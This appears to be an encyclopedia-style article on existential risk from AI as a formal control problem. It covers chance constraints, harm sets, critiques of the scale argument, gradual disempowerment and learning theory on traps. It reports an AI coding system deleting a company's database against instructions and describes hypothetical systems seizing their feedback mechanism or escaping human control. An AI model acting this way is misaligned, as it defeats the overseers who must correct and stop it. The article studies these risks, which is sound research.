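# Existential risk from AI as a formal control problem

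## The programme, its origins and the parts of a control problem

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. One line of AI safety research treats this risk as a mathematical problem. Researchers try to define exactly which outcomes would be irreparable, how an AI system's actions could lead to them, and which rules for building or running the system keep the chance of these outcomes very small. If no rule does so, the solution is to not build or release the system.

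Researchers use several names for this work, including provably beneficial AI, existential safety and guaranteed safe AI. Three critics, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, describe research on existential risk in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (2021) as the effort to "mathematically formalize control strategies" that help people avoid creating systems whose deployment would cause "irreparable harm to human civilization". Gilbert worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where some of this research is done. The three also argue that mathematics alone cannot settle what counts as safe. Their description captures the aim well, but their account of the method, which centres on machines that learn what people value, fits some members of the programme much better than others.

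### Origins

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of feedback and control in machines and living things), stated the worry in terms that the field still uses. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins with programs that learned to play checkers and could beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener worried that a fast machine may finish acting before people get the information they need to correct it. He compared the human overseer to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because no signals come back about the position of the limbs. If the machine's action is also irrevocable, the outcome depends on the objective that people gave it at the start. Wiener's gravest example was nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would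 probably wipe out humanity, and a machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good added the idea of an "intelligence explosion". A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still, and so on. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

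The philosopher Nick Bostrom made that condition the subject of a book, *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined the control problem as "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do" (quoted in Agar 2016, *Don’t Worry about Superintelligence*). According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the book's ninth chapter, Bostrom split the problem in two. The sponsors of an AI project need its developers to carry out their wishes, and the developers need the AI to carry out theirs. The first problem also arises in ordinary employment, but the second is new. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris 2021) sets out Bostrom's reasoning as a chain of premises. People could build a system with a decisive advantage over human intelligence, and might then be unable to control it. High intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Almost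 any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources that people also need. The argument concludes that people could build an AI system that threatens their existence. This is a claim about what is possible, and Vold and Harris put the probability very low.

Agar accepts that nobody has solved the control problem, but compares it to the problem of making car batteries last longer. Engineers do not yet know how to do that, but they know the solution will come from ordinary progress in their field. Agar concludes that delaying AI research would only delay a solution to the control problem. He is confident because he expects machines to gain the ability to act in the world gradually, which he thinks gives people ample protection. His reasoning holds as long as each mistake along the way leaves people able to fix the next one. Wiener was concerned about mistakes that take away that ability, and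 a formal bound on catastrophe is useful only if such mistakes can happen.

In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, turned the control problem into a research plan. He defines the problem as keeping systems of arbitrarily high intelligence strictly under human control, and traces the danger to objectives that people specify wrongly. He proposes a machine whose only purpose is to realise human values and which starts out uncertain what those values are. Russell and his collaborators modelled the human and the machine as two players in a mathematical game. In some cases they proved that the human does better with the machine than without it, under assumptions that he calls "reasonable (if not strictly true)".

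Critch and Krueger (2020) chose a narrower goal in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. Proving that a system benefits humanity requires defining what benefits humanity, and people agree on that far less readily than they agree that extinction is bad. Critch and Krueger therefore examined twenty-nine research directions, only one of which was learning human preferences, for their use in preventing extinction by AI technology whose effects people could not stop. They knew of no earlier technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length, so the programme is quite young under its own name.

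In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues then applied to AI the standards engineers use to certify aircraft and nuclear plants. They ask for a proof or a numerical bound showing that an AI system meets a mathematical specification within a model of the world. Russell is one of the seventeen authors, although his earlier essay had compared provable restrictions on behaviour to writing loophole-free tax law for superintelligent tax evaders.

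### A reservoir as a control problem

Much of the programme's mathematics comes from control theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards how to act. A small example illustrates most of the concepts.

An operator runs a reservoir for thirty days and must keep the water below the brim of the dam. Each morning the water is low, high or over the brim, and the operator sets the gates to a target of low or high for the next morning. On a dry day the water reaches the target. Each day has a 1 in 100 chance of a storm, which leaves the water one level above where it began, so a storm over a high reservoir sends water over the dam. A day that begins high earns 3 points from the sale of electricity, and a day that begins low earns 1. If the water goes over the brim, the dam fails and no later day earns anything.

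This is a Markov decision process, a model in which each action moves the world from one state to another with given probabilities and yields a reward. The three levels are the states and the two targets are the actions. "Markov" means that the odds of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the water reached its present level. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "aim high every day". The harm set is the set of states that count as catastrophic, here only "over the brim". The safety specification is a mathematical statement of what is acceptable, here that the water never enters the harm set during the thirty days. A specification can include further requirements, for instance that the water be low within two days of any storm warning. More reward is always better, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able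 to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no incentive to go further.

Three policies, each starting from low water, show what is at stake.

| Policy | Expected points in thirty days | Chance that the dam fails |
|---|---|---|
| Aim high every day | 77 | 25% |
| Aim low until near the end, so that only the last four days begin high | 38 | 4.2% |
| Aim low every day | 31 | 0.3% |

An operator who wants only points will aim high every day. A fine of 100 points for a failed dam would not change this, because it lowers the operator's score by 25 points on average, while switching to either of the safer policies lowers it by about 40 points or more. A much larger fine would work, but someone would have to choose its size, and there is no agreement on how many points to deduct for the end of a civilisation.

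### The general form

The alternative to a price is a cap. Write π for the policy, V(π) for its expected value, H for the harm set, s_t for the state at time t, T for the end of the period and ε for the largest probability of catastrophe that people will tolerate. The problem is then:

> Choose π to maximise V(π), subject to Pr(s_t ∈ H for some t ≤ T) ≤ ε.

The programme also includes the option of not deploying the system at all. If the authorities set ε at 5%, the operator may keep the water high for the last four days but not for the whole month. At 1%, "aim low every day" is the only one of the three policies that is acceptable. At 0.1%, none is acceptable, because storms on two successive days can defeat even the most careful operator, so the river should be left without a dam.

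Engineers know this form well, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it as a "joint chance constraint". In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a policy is (1 − δ)-safe if it keeps the system inside a safe set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, which is the same condition with δ for ε. *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the control theorist's notation, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, ξ_t), where x is the state (the water level), u the control input (the gates) and ξ the disturbance (the rain). The version closest to existential risk appears in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), where the unsafe set is absorbing, meaning that a system that enters it can never leave. *Towards Probabilistically Safe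 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the form for humanoid and flying robots.

Much of the difficulty lies in the words "for some t". According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, most researchers approximate the constraint instead of handling it directly. One common substitute limits the expected number of steps that the system spends in the harm set. That number is never smaller than the probability of entering the set, so limiting it also limits the probability, but it can be much larger when the harm is permanent. For the policy that keeps the reservoir high on the last four days, the expected number of days over the brim is about 0.14, because a dam that fails early stays failed. A limit of 0.05 would therefore rule out a policy whose true chance of failure is 4.2%. Counting only the day of entry removes the discrepancy.

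The length of the period matters even more. "Aim low every day" looks very safe over a month. Over fifty years, storms on two successive days become likely, and the probability that the dam fails under the same policy rises above 80%. A bound on the probability of catastrophe therefore means little without a stated period, and the natural period for a harm that would fall on all future generations has no end. Some researchers discount the future, so that later steps count for less. This is a reasonable convenience for a robot, but it is awkward when the harm extends to all future generations.

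To solve the control problem for an AI system, researchers need a definition of the harm, a model of the world, a model of the AI system, a strategy, and evidence that the strategy works. All of these are easier to supply for a reservoir. Anyone can see whether water is over a dam, but people disagree about which losses a civilisation could recover from. Engineers can estimate the odds of a storm from rainfall records, while a world model for a general-purpose AI system may have to cover how people behave. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model can describe human behaviour both accurately and intelligibly.

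Gates also go where the operator sets them, whereas an AI system may learn something other than what its designers specified. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a system that learns from human feedback and takes control of the feedback mechanism instead of doing what people want. For AI, the strategy may be a policy that the system itself follows, a separate component that blocks dangerous actions, or a decision to keep the system switched off. A page of arithmetic is enough evidence for a problem with three water levels and two actions, but for a large AI system researchers must rely on proofs about simplified models, tests, or both.

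### Two meanings of "control"

In control theory, controlling a system means choosing inputs that keep it within acceptable states as it changes. A systems-engineering text that Dobbe and colleagues quote uses "control" in this sense when it describes safety as "a control problem". The goal is to enforce constraints on the system's parts, including people and organisations, and on how those parts interact.

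In everyday speech, control is about who holds power, and Bostrom and Russell mostly use the word in that sense. For Critch and Krueger, it means that people can keep charge of what happens with an AI system, or take charge again after losing it, above all when they can no longer understand the system or instruct it by the usual means. Their examples are shutting the system down, repairing it and dismantling it. They note that shutting it down could be considered a special instruction that overrides all the others.

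A system can be under control in one of these senses but not the other. It might satisfy the constraint by staying out of the harm set forever, even though people had lost the power to stop it. People can also cause the harm while they still have power over the system. Critch and Krueger's list of routes to extinction includes a development team that knows its system is dangerous and deploys it by choice. Researchers can join the two senses by counting "people can no longer correct or stop the system" as a state in the harm set. The bound ε then limits the chance of losing power over the system as well as the chance of the damage that might follow.

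## What counts as irreparable harm to civilisation

To cap the chance of irreparable harm to a civilisation, researchers first have to define the harm set, meaning the conditions of the world that count as such harm. They do not all include the same conditions.

### Existential risk and prepotent AI

Bostrom opened the academic study of existential risk with an article in 2002. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, quote his definition of an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he specified that the extinction must be premature and that the lost potential must be for desirable development. The philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition in 2020 to a threat to humanity's long-term potential. Besides extinction, these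 definitions cover a society that collapses and never recovers, or one that becomes a permanent dystopia.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom counts a risk as existential only if it is both global and terminal, which excludes genocide and worldwide suffering that humanity outlives. Bostrom called such events endurable only in the sense that humanity could eventually recover, and did not consider them minor. In a control problem, engineers can meet the objection simply by imposing several constraints at once, each with its own harm set and cap. The objection still applies to anyone who caps only the largest harm.

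Critch and Krueger wanted a starting point that did not depend on an account of humanity's potential. They call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, agriculture and industry included, and if no group of living people could stop or reverse the change, even by unanimous agreement. Redirecting the change does not count as stopping it. A system could be prepotent without surpassing people at everything. It might outperform all the world's scientists and engineers at research, persuade nations to give up control of their resources, or copy itself and use up resources faster than people could respond. Critch and Krueger compare a system that copies itself this way to a virus, which can kill its host without being more intelligent.

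A prepotent system need not kill anyone. Critch and Krueger call a system "unsurvivable" only if it creates conditions in which the human species cannot live. They argue that a prepotent system would probably be unsurvivable unless its makers took great care. People need particular air, water, food and temperatures, while machines already work under the ocean and on Mars, so an arbitrary change to the planet would probably cross one of the many limits on human life. Nobody has a theory of how much care would be enough.

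### Sets of states that nobody can leave

Each definition specifies a set of states. A set is absorbing if the world cannot leave it after entering. Formally, a set A is absorbing if Pr(s′ ∈ A | s, a) = 1 for every state s in A and every action a, where s′ is the next state.

| Harm set | States in the set | Can the world leave it? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No people are alive | No |
| Unsurvivable AI | Extinction will follow whatever people do, or has already happened | No |
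| Prepotent AI | An AI system is changing the Earth and people can neither stop nor reverse the change | Not by human action |
| Existential catastrophe | Humanity is extinct or has permanently lost most of its potential | No, by definition |

The unsurvivable states form an absorbing set. If some action in one of these states had even a small chance of leading outside the set, people could take that action and, if it succeeded, follow a policy that gave them a chance of survival. They would then have had a chance of survival in the original state too, so that state could not have been unsurvivable.

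The set of unsurvivable states, from which extinction can no longer be avoided, matters more for control than extinction itself. If a constraint covers thirty years and forbids only extinction, a system could make extinction inevitable in the thirtieth year without breaking the constraint. Including every unsurvivable state in the harm set rules this out.

Prepotence gives a weaker guarantee of permanence, because its definition rules out escape through human action but the AI system might still break down or stop without human intervention. Bostrom's definition includes permanence, so nobody can tell whether a catastrophe has happened without knowing which futures remain possible and how good they are. Extinction is easy to define but leaves out permanent dystopias, and Bostrom's broader definition requires an agreed measure of value.

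The phrase "whatever people do" makes the harm set too small, because it assumes that people always choose their best action. Critch and Krueger point out that humanity could go extinct even though people were able to prevent it at every moment up to the end. A more realistic harm set would also include states that people could escape in principle but, given how they actually behave, would not.

Researchers also disagree about whether losing power over AI is itself a catastrophe. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, distinguishes four outcomes: extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, and a loss of control in which AI systems hold political power but leave people free in their private lives. It counts all of these as existential except the loss of control. The harm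 set can still include loss of control as a precaution, since people who cannot stop a system have little protection if it later takes away their autonomy.

### How chances of survival multiply

The chance of staying out of an absorbing set for N years is (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − r_N), where r₁ is the risk in the first year, r₂ is the risk in the second year for a world that survived the first, and so on. With a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of survival is about 37% after a century and below 1% after five centuries. If the risk starts at 1% and halves each year, the chance of survival is about 98% after a century and still about 98% after a million years.

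Even if the yearly risk keeps falling, the chance of surviving forever can still be zero. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. The chance of survival is about 95% after a century and 87% after a million years, but it still approaches zero over time. The chance of surviving forever stays above zero only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total. One way to keep that total below some ε for all time is to allow a risk of ε/2 in the first year, ε/4 in the second, and so on, which leaves only about a millionth of ε for the twentieth year.

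Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use the same arithmetic to argue against the hope that people can oversee powerful AI systems indefinitely. Overseers sometimes miss things and shutdown switches sometimes fail, and over thousands of years these small risks accumulate unless they are perfectly correlated. Correlation makes a large difference, because uncertainty about whether a safety method works does not compound the way independent yearly risks do. If there is an even chance that a method leaves a 2% risk every year and an even chance that it leaves none, the risk in the first year is 1%, as in the constant case, but the chance of surviving a century is 57%.

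### The argument from scale

The philosopher Derek Parfit judged a war that kills everyone to be many times worse than one that kills 99% of humanity, because it also prevents all the lives that would have followed. Bostrom calculated that if a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, the future holds 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save a hundred million lives on average. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill estimated on similar grounds that early searches for dangerous asteroids cost fourteen cents per expected life saved, whereas malaria bed nets save a life for about $5,000.

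A simpler version of the argument doesn't depend on counting future people. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) states the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, but the engineers Richard Feynman surveyed after the *Challenger* explosion put the true figure near 1 in 100. The shuttle carried seven people. For AI that might threaten eight billion, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

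Price's figure could serve as a value for ε, but the risk would accumulate over many deployments. If each deployment of a dangerous system carried an independent risk of one in ten million, a hundred thousand deployments would carry a total risk of about 1%.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the ethical assumptions behind the argument from scale but disputes its arithmetic. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) starts from a simple model of Ord's, in which every century of human life has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

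Suppose that people reduce this century's risk r by a fraction f and leave later risks as they are. Their chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If they survive, they have this century's value v plus the value of the future, v(1 − r)/r, which together make v/r. The expected gain is f × r × v/r, or f × v. The size of the risk cancels out because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but a shorter expected future to protect. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, and so is halving a 2% risk. Removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one century.

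Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions. If each century is more valuable than the last, reducing risk is worth more, especially when later risk is low. If value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 centuries when the risk is 20% per century, and almost 50,000 centuries when it is 0.2%. If all centuries are equally valuable but people could cut the risk by a tenth in every century, the gain at 20% risk would be only five-ninths of a century.

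Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this reasoning to Bostrom's hundred million lives. Bostrom's calculation treats a reduction of 10⁻⁸ in the total risk over a billion years as a small change. Humanity has at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long only if the risk in each century is below about two in a million. Many writers on existential risk put the risk per century between 15% and 20%. The seemingly small reduction therefore requires a risk about a hundred thousand times lower than their estimates, in every century for a billion years.

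Risks from other sources reduce the gain further. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved, on one of their three models. When Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% per century to their calculation, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. Likewise, protecting people from extinction caused by AI is worth less if something else is likely to kill them soon afterwards.

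### Will the risk fall?

Defenders of the argument from scale can reply that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation acquires the power to destroy itself before it learns to manage that power. If risk is high now but will soon be very low, surviving this period secures a very long future. *High risk, low reward* includes a formula for this case, with a 20% risk per century during the dangerous period. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

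| Risk per century afterwards | Two dangerous centuries | Ten | Fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The argument is strong only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% chance of death on each day of a weekend with one who faces it on each day of a year. It makes sense for the first person to spend heavily on safety, but the second is almost certain to die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

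Sagan and Ord expect humanity to grow wiser, but Thorstad finds this too vague to support a fall in risk of several orders of magnitude. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so even a fully united humanity would have at most twenty times as strong a reason to act as such a country has now. In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that as people grow richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should move workers and research into safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad replies that risks from AI and engineered diseases come mainly from new technology, whereas consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's model. Safety research can also create dangers, since people who can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can deflect one towards it. Aschenbrenner also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety,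 but each country would rather let others pay. According to a comment on the forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the crux is instead whether safety research lowers risk exponentially, and fast enough.

In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) replies to Thorstad by appealing to the prospect of settling space, but agrees that dealing with risks one at a time will not solve the problem. Separate settlements would help against disasters that could not reach all of them, such as an asteroid, but might not help against a hostile AI system able to travel or transmit itself.

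The one reply that Thorstad leaves unanswered is the most relevant here. Bostrom suggested that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. Critch and Krueger also allow that safe AI might automate defences against other catastrophes. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the resulting safety would last, because each new capability may arrive before the methods that make it safe. Even if those methods usually come first, the periods of danger add up over a long enough time. An AI system that could permanently control every other risk would also very probably be prepotent, so Bostrom's proposal would probably require the kind of system that Critch and Krueger advise people to avoid.

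Thorstad's objections weaken the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than any other good, but there is still reason for a cap. On his simplest model, removing a 20% risk is still worth a fifth of the whole future, which is a full century of human life, and Price's rule is based on the people alive today. Thorstad's formulas do make caps that cover only one period look much less valuable, because the benefit of surviving this century depends on what happens in the next.

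*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) raises a different objection to prioritising existential risk. Bostrom proposed that people who care equally about all generations should concentrate solely on reducing existential risk. The paper argues that this would be right if likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless, and that people can influence the long-term future in many other ways. The constrained problem allows for these other ways, because a policy must still maximise value once the chance of catastrophe is below the cap. But a harm set divides all futures into two classes, and the cap treats those outside the set as equally safe.

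### Harms that build up

The calculations so far treat catastrophe as one step from an ordinary state into the harm set. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this a decisive risk. The standard example is a superintelligent system that overpowers humanity. Her second type, accumulative risk, grows through many smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, insecure computer systems, mass surveillance and economic shocks. These disruptions weaken institutions and aggravate one another until an event that a healthier society would have survived causes irreversible collapse.

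Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had already described part of this process using Ord's notion of an existential risk factor, a condition, such as a war between great powers, that makes catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond. They argue that existing AI can act as such a factor, for instance by contributing to an arms race that discourages safety precautions and international cooperation.

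*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could permanently lose their influence over civilisation without a hostile AI system or a single decisive event, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to make and spread it. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to attend to what people want, and people have less power to make them do so. Losses of influence in one area spread to the others, because wealth buys political power and politics shapes the economy.

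Whether disempowerment is irreparable depends largely on whether people would use their remaining votes, property and laws while these still worked. Each step could be reversed, but a firm or country that reversed alone would lose ground to its competitors. Cappelen and colleagues make the related point that bans on AI research become harder to impose as people build AI more deeply into their economies and private lives. This resembles the extinction that people could have prevented at every moment, except that people lose power instead of dying.

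The formalism can still represent harms of this kind, but its world model must become a model of society. The state must record how far the erosion has gone, for example how much income people earn from work or how well courts and elections function.

The constraint must also cover many systems together. If a thousand developers each kept their risk of catastrophe to 0.1%, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63%. Systems that are harmless alone can also be dangerous in combination. Critch and Krueger imagine a group running an AI system that is not prepotent because it lacks one ability. Another group publishes an algorithm, and the system learns about it and gains the missing ability. It is now prepotent, though neither group alone built a prepotent system. Checking either group's product against a safety specification in isolation could miss this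 danger.

### Degrees of irreversibility

If a harm builds up gradually, the ability to undo it may also shrink gradually. For example, if dependence on AI were measured in levels, the chance of reversing the trend in any year might be one half at level 1, a quarter at level 2, an eighth at level 3, and so on. The average wait for a reversal would then be two years at level 1, about a thousand years at level 10 and about a million at level 20. No level is absorbing, because reversal always remains possible, but for people living at level 20 the harm would be permanent in practice.

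One approach replaces the yes-or-no question of whether people can recover with a probability. For each state s, let R(s) be the best chance people have of returning to an acceptable state within τ years and at a cost of no more than c. The harm set contains every state for which R(s) is below some threshold δ. A state is strictly irreparable if R(s) is zero however large τ and c become. With smaller values of τ and c, the set also includes harms that people could eventually repair. For instance, the near-extinction that Cappelen and colleagues describe would belong in the set if τ were a century, but might not if τ were a hundred thousand years. Someone has to choose τ, c and δ, because they can't be derived mathematically. Since the world can sometimes leave this set, the constraint should limit the chance of entering it at all.

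Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grade loss of control by severity and permanence. They found that official definitions differ on whether control must be hard to regain. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, that covers a recent case in which a coding system deleted a company's database against instructions. The *International AI Safety Report* requires "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes that case.

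Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They scored each on severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and on persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They defined three grades. A "deviation" is easy to contain and does less than about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold adapted from one the American government uses for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great harm that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity. Of the 12 scenarios, eight were bounded and four were strict, and all four strict ones ended in extinction.

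The strict grade corresponds closely to an absorbing set, and the bounded grade covers most harms between an ordinary accident and the end of civilisation. The scoring is much cruder than these definitions. Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for severity and persistence, so the two axes of their graph carry the same information, and a modest but permanent harm has no place on it. Their persistence score also measures how hard it is to stop a harm in progress, not how hard it is to repair the damage. They compare this to halting a row of falling dominoes without standing the fallen ones back up. An epidemic that burned out within a year would score low on persistence even if the society it struck never recovered.

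Stix and colleagues also describe loss of control as a "creeping problem", in which people may be unable to say when they lost control and the damage may appear only later. But they leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain. Their scale of permanence therefore omits the gradual harms that most need one.

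## Why learning by trial and error fails when a mistake is permanent

To avoid states that allow no return, a system must identify which actions lead to them before taking those actions. Machine learning systems usually learn what an action does by trying it, observing the result and adjusting. The mathematical guarantees for such systems nearly always assume that the system can recover from any single mistake.

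### Regret and recoverable mistakes

Theorists judge a learner by its regret, which is how much worse it does than a reference policy over the same period. Suppose the best policy earns one point every round, and a learner does the same except in √T of its T rounds, when it earns nothing. Its regret is √T, which is 10 points over 100 rounds, or 10% of the best policy's total, and 1,000 points over a million rounds, or 0.1%. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and an algorithm with sublinear regret is called "no-regret". The name is misleading, because total regret can grow forever as long as the average per round shrinks to zero.

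*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that most learning algorithms with formal performance guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour to see what works. This approach succeeds only if later gains can make up for early losses, which theorists usually assume. In bandit problems, where a learner chooses repeatedly among actions that have no lasting effect, they assume a limit on the loss from any one action. In Markov decision processes, where actions change the state of the world, they assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, or they return it to the starting state at regular intervals.

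Some theorists instead compare the learner with the best that any policy could do from the learner's present position. By this measure, a robot car that has driven off a cliff incurs no further regret, because no policy could do better from the bottom.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that forces regret to grow linearly with time. If algorithms must handle a wide enough range of environments, those with sublinear regret under the weaker definitions of regret eventually enter every trap they encounter. This is tolerable in a simulation, but not for a spacecraft or a surgical robot.

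### Heaven or Hell

No learner, however clever, can be sure of avoiding traps without some information about where its actions lead. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem from *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), a learner has two untried actions. One leads to a state that yields a point in every later round, and the other leads to a state that yields nothing. The learner can't leave either state, and it has no way to tell beforehand which action leads to which.

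Let p be the probability that the learner chooses action 1. If action 1 leads to Heaven, the learner's expected regret over T rounds is (1 − p)(T − 1). In the mirror-image world, where action 1 leads to Hell, it is p(T − 1). These add up to T − 1 for any p, so in at least one of the worlds the learner's expected regret is at least half the available reward. Over 1,001 rounds, that is at least 500 points out of 1,000.

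The learner has no evidence before its first choice, and the evidence it gets afterwards comes too late to use. More computing power doesn't help. The learner needs prior knowledge of which actions are safe, or somebody to ask.

### Sums and products

In the 2024 model of Plaut, Zhu and Russell, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The learner tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, whereas regret is usually calculated by adding up losses.

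Two learners each act for 100 rounds. The first has a 0.99 chance of safety in every round. The second is safe in 99 rounds and certain to cause disaster in the other. If each round's payoff is its chance of safety, both learners' payoffs add up to 99, so they are equal under a theory that sums payoffs. But the first learner has a 0.37 chance of surviving all 100 rounds, while the second has no chance.

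Sublinear regret on the sum therefore does not protect the learner. A learner with a risk of 1/√T in each of T rounds has a sublinear regret of √T against a perfectly safe policy. Over 10,000 rounds, its risk is 1% per round, and its chance of surviving them all is less than one in 10⁴³. Even a total regret of 1, which both learners above have, is too much.

The total risk has to shrink towards zero as the period gets longer, even though every extra round can only add risk. A learner that knows in advance how long the period will be can achieve this by taking more care in every round of a longer one.

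### Agents that try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that meet a weaker standard than sublinear regret, called asymptotic optimality. An agent meets this standard if, in every computable environment (one whose probabilities a computer could calculate), it eventually does as well as any policy could from its current position. Even an agent in a trap can meet it, since no policy could do better from there.

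Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or it becomes inaccessible to such an agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. They call the loss of that ability incapacitation, because capable agents in the real world nearly always have some means of destroying themselves. They point to mental hospitals, which recognise that even a pen gives a patient this capacity.

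The proof rests on an assumption called "No Heaven", which rules out near-maximal reward forever in the true environment. It then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action a few times and then abandons it for good, although opportunities to try it keep arising.
2. Imagine another world that matches the real one exactly so far, but in which one more attempt would bring maximal reward forever.
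3. The agent's experience fits both worlds. In the imagined one, its refusal to try again costs it a fortune at every later opportunity, so it is not asymptotically optimal there.
4. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable world must therefore keep trying everything, infinitely often.
5. If some course of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − ε)^k, which falls to zero.

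The third step of the proof needs the No Heaven assumption because an agent that already receives near-maximal reward gives up almost nothing by ignoring the possibility of maximal reward. Even without the assumption, all the asymptotically optimal agents that researchers had designed by then explore enough to be destroyed or incapacitated.

The theorem concerns an infinite lifetime, so it doesn't show when the disaster would happen. It also applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable world in advance, and an agent can avoid this result by not trying to be optimal in every world. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent, one that weighs possible worlds by probability, with a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5. Another action may start to give a reward of 1 at some unknown time. At the outset, testing it has an expected value of 0.59. After a failed test at step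 100, the expected value of another test is less than 0.46, so the agent stops testing for good, and may miss the higher reward.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose that an agent leave its exploration to a mentor, a supervisor who can act on its behalf. Their agent, Mentee, is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from watching. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of handing over control falls to zero.

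In a test on a 10 × 10 grid, each cell had a 20% chance of holding a permanent trap. Mentee's mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise wandered at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The mentor took about 7% of the steps.

The guarantee covers only exploration. Mentee could still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it wrongly believed its actions were safe. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses that gap with an agent that is pessimistic about anything new.

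### When to ask

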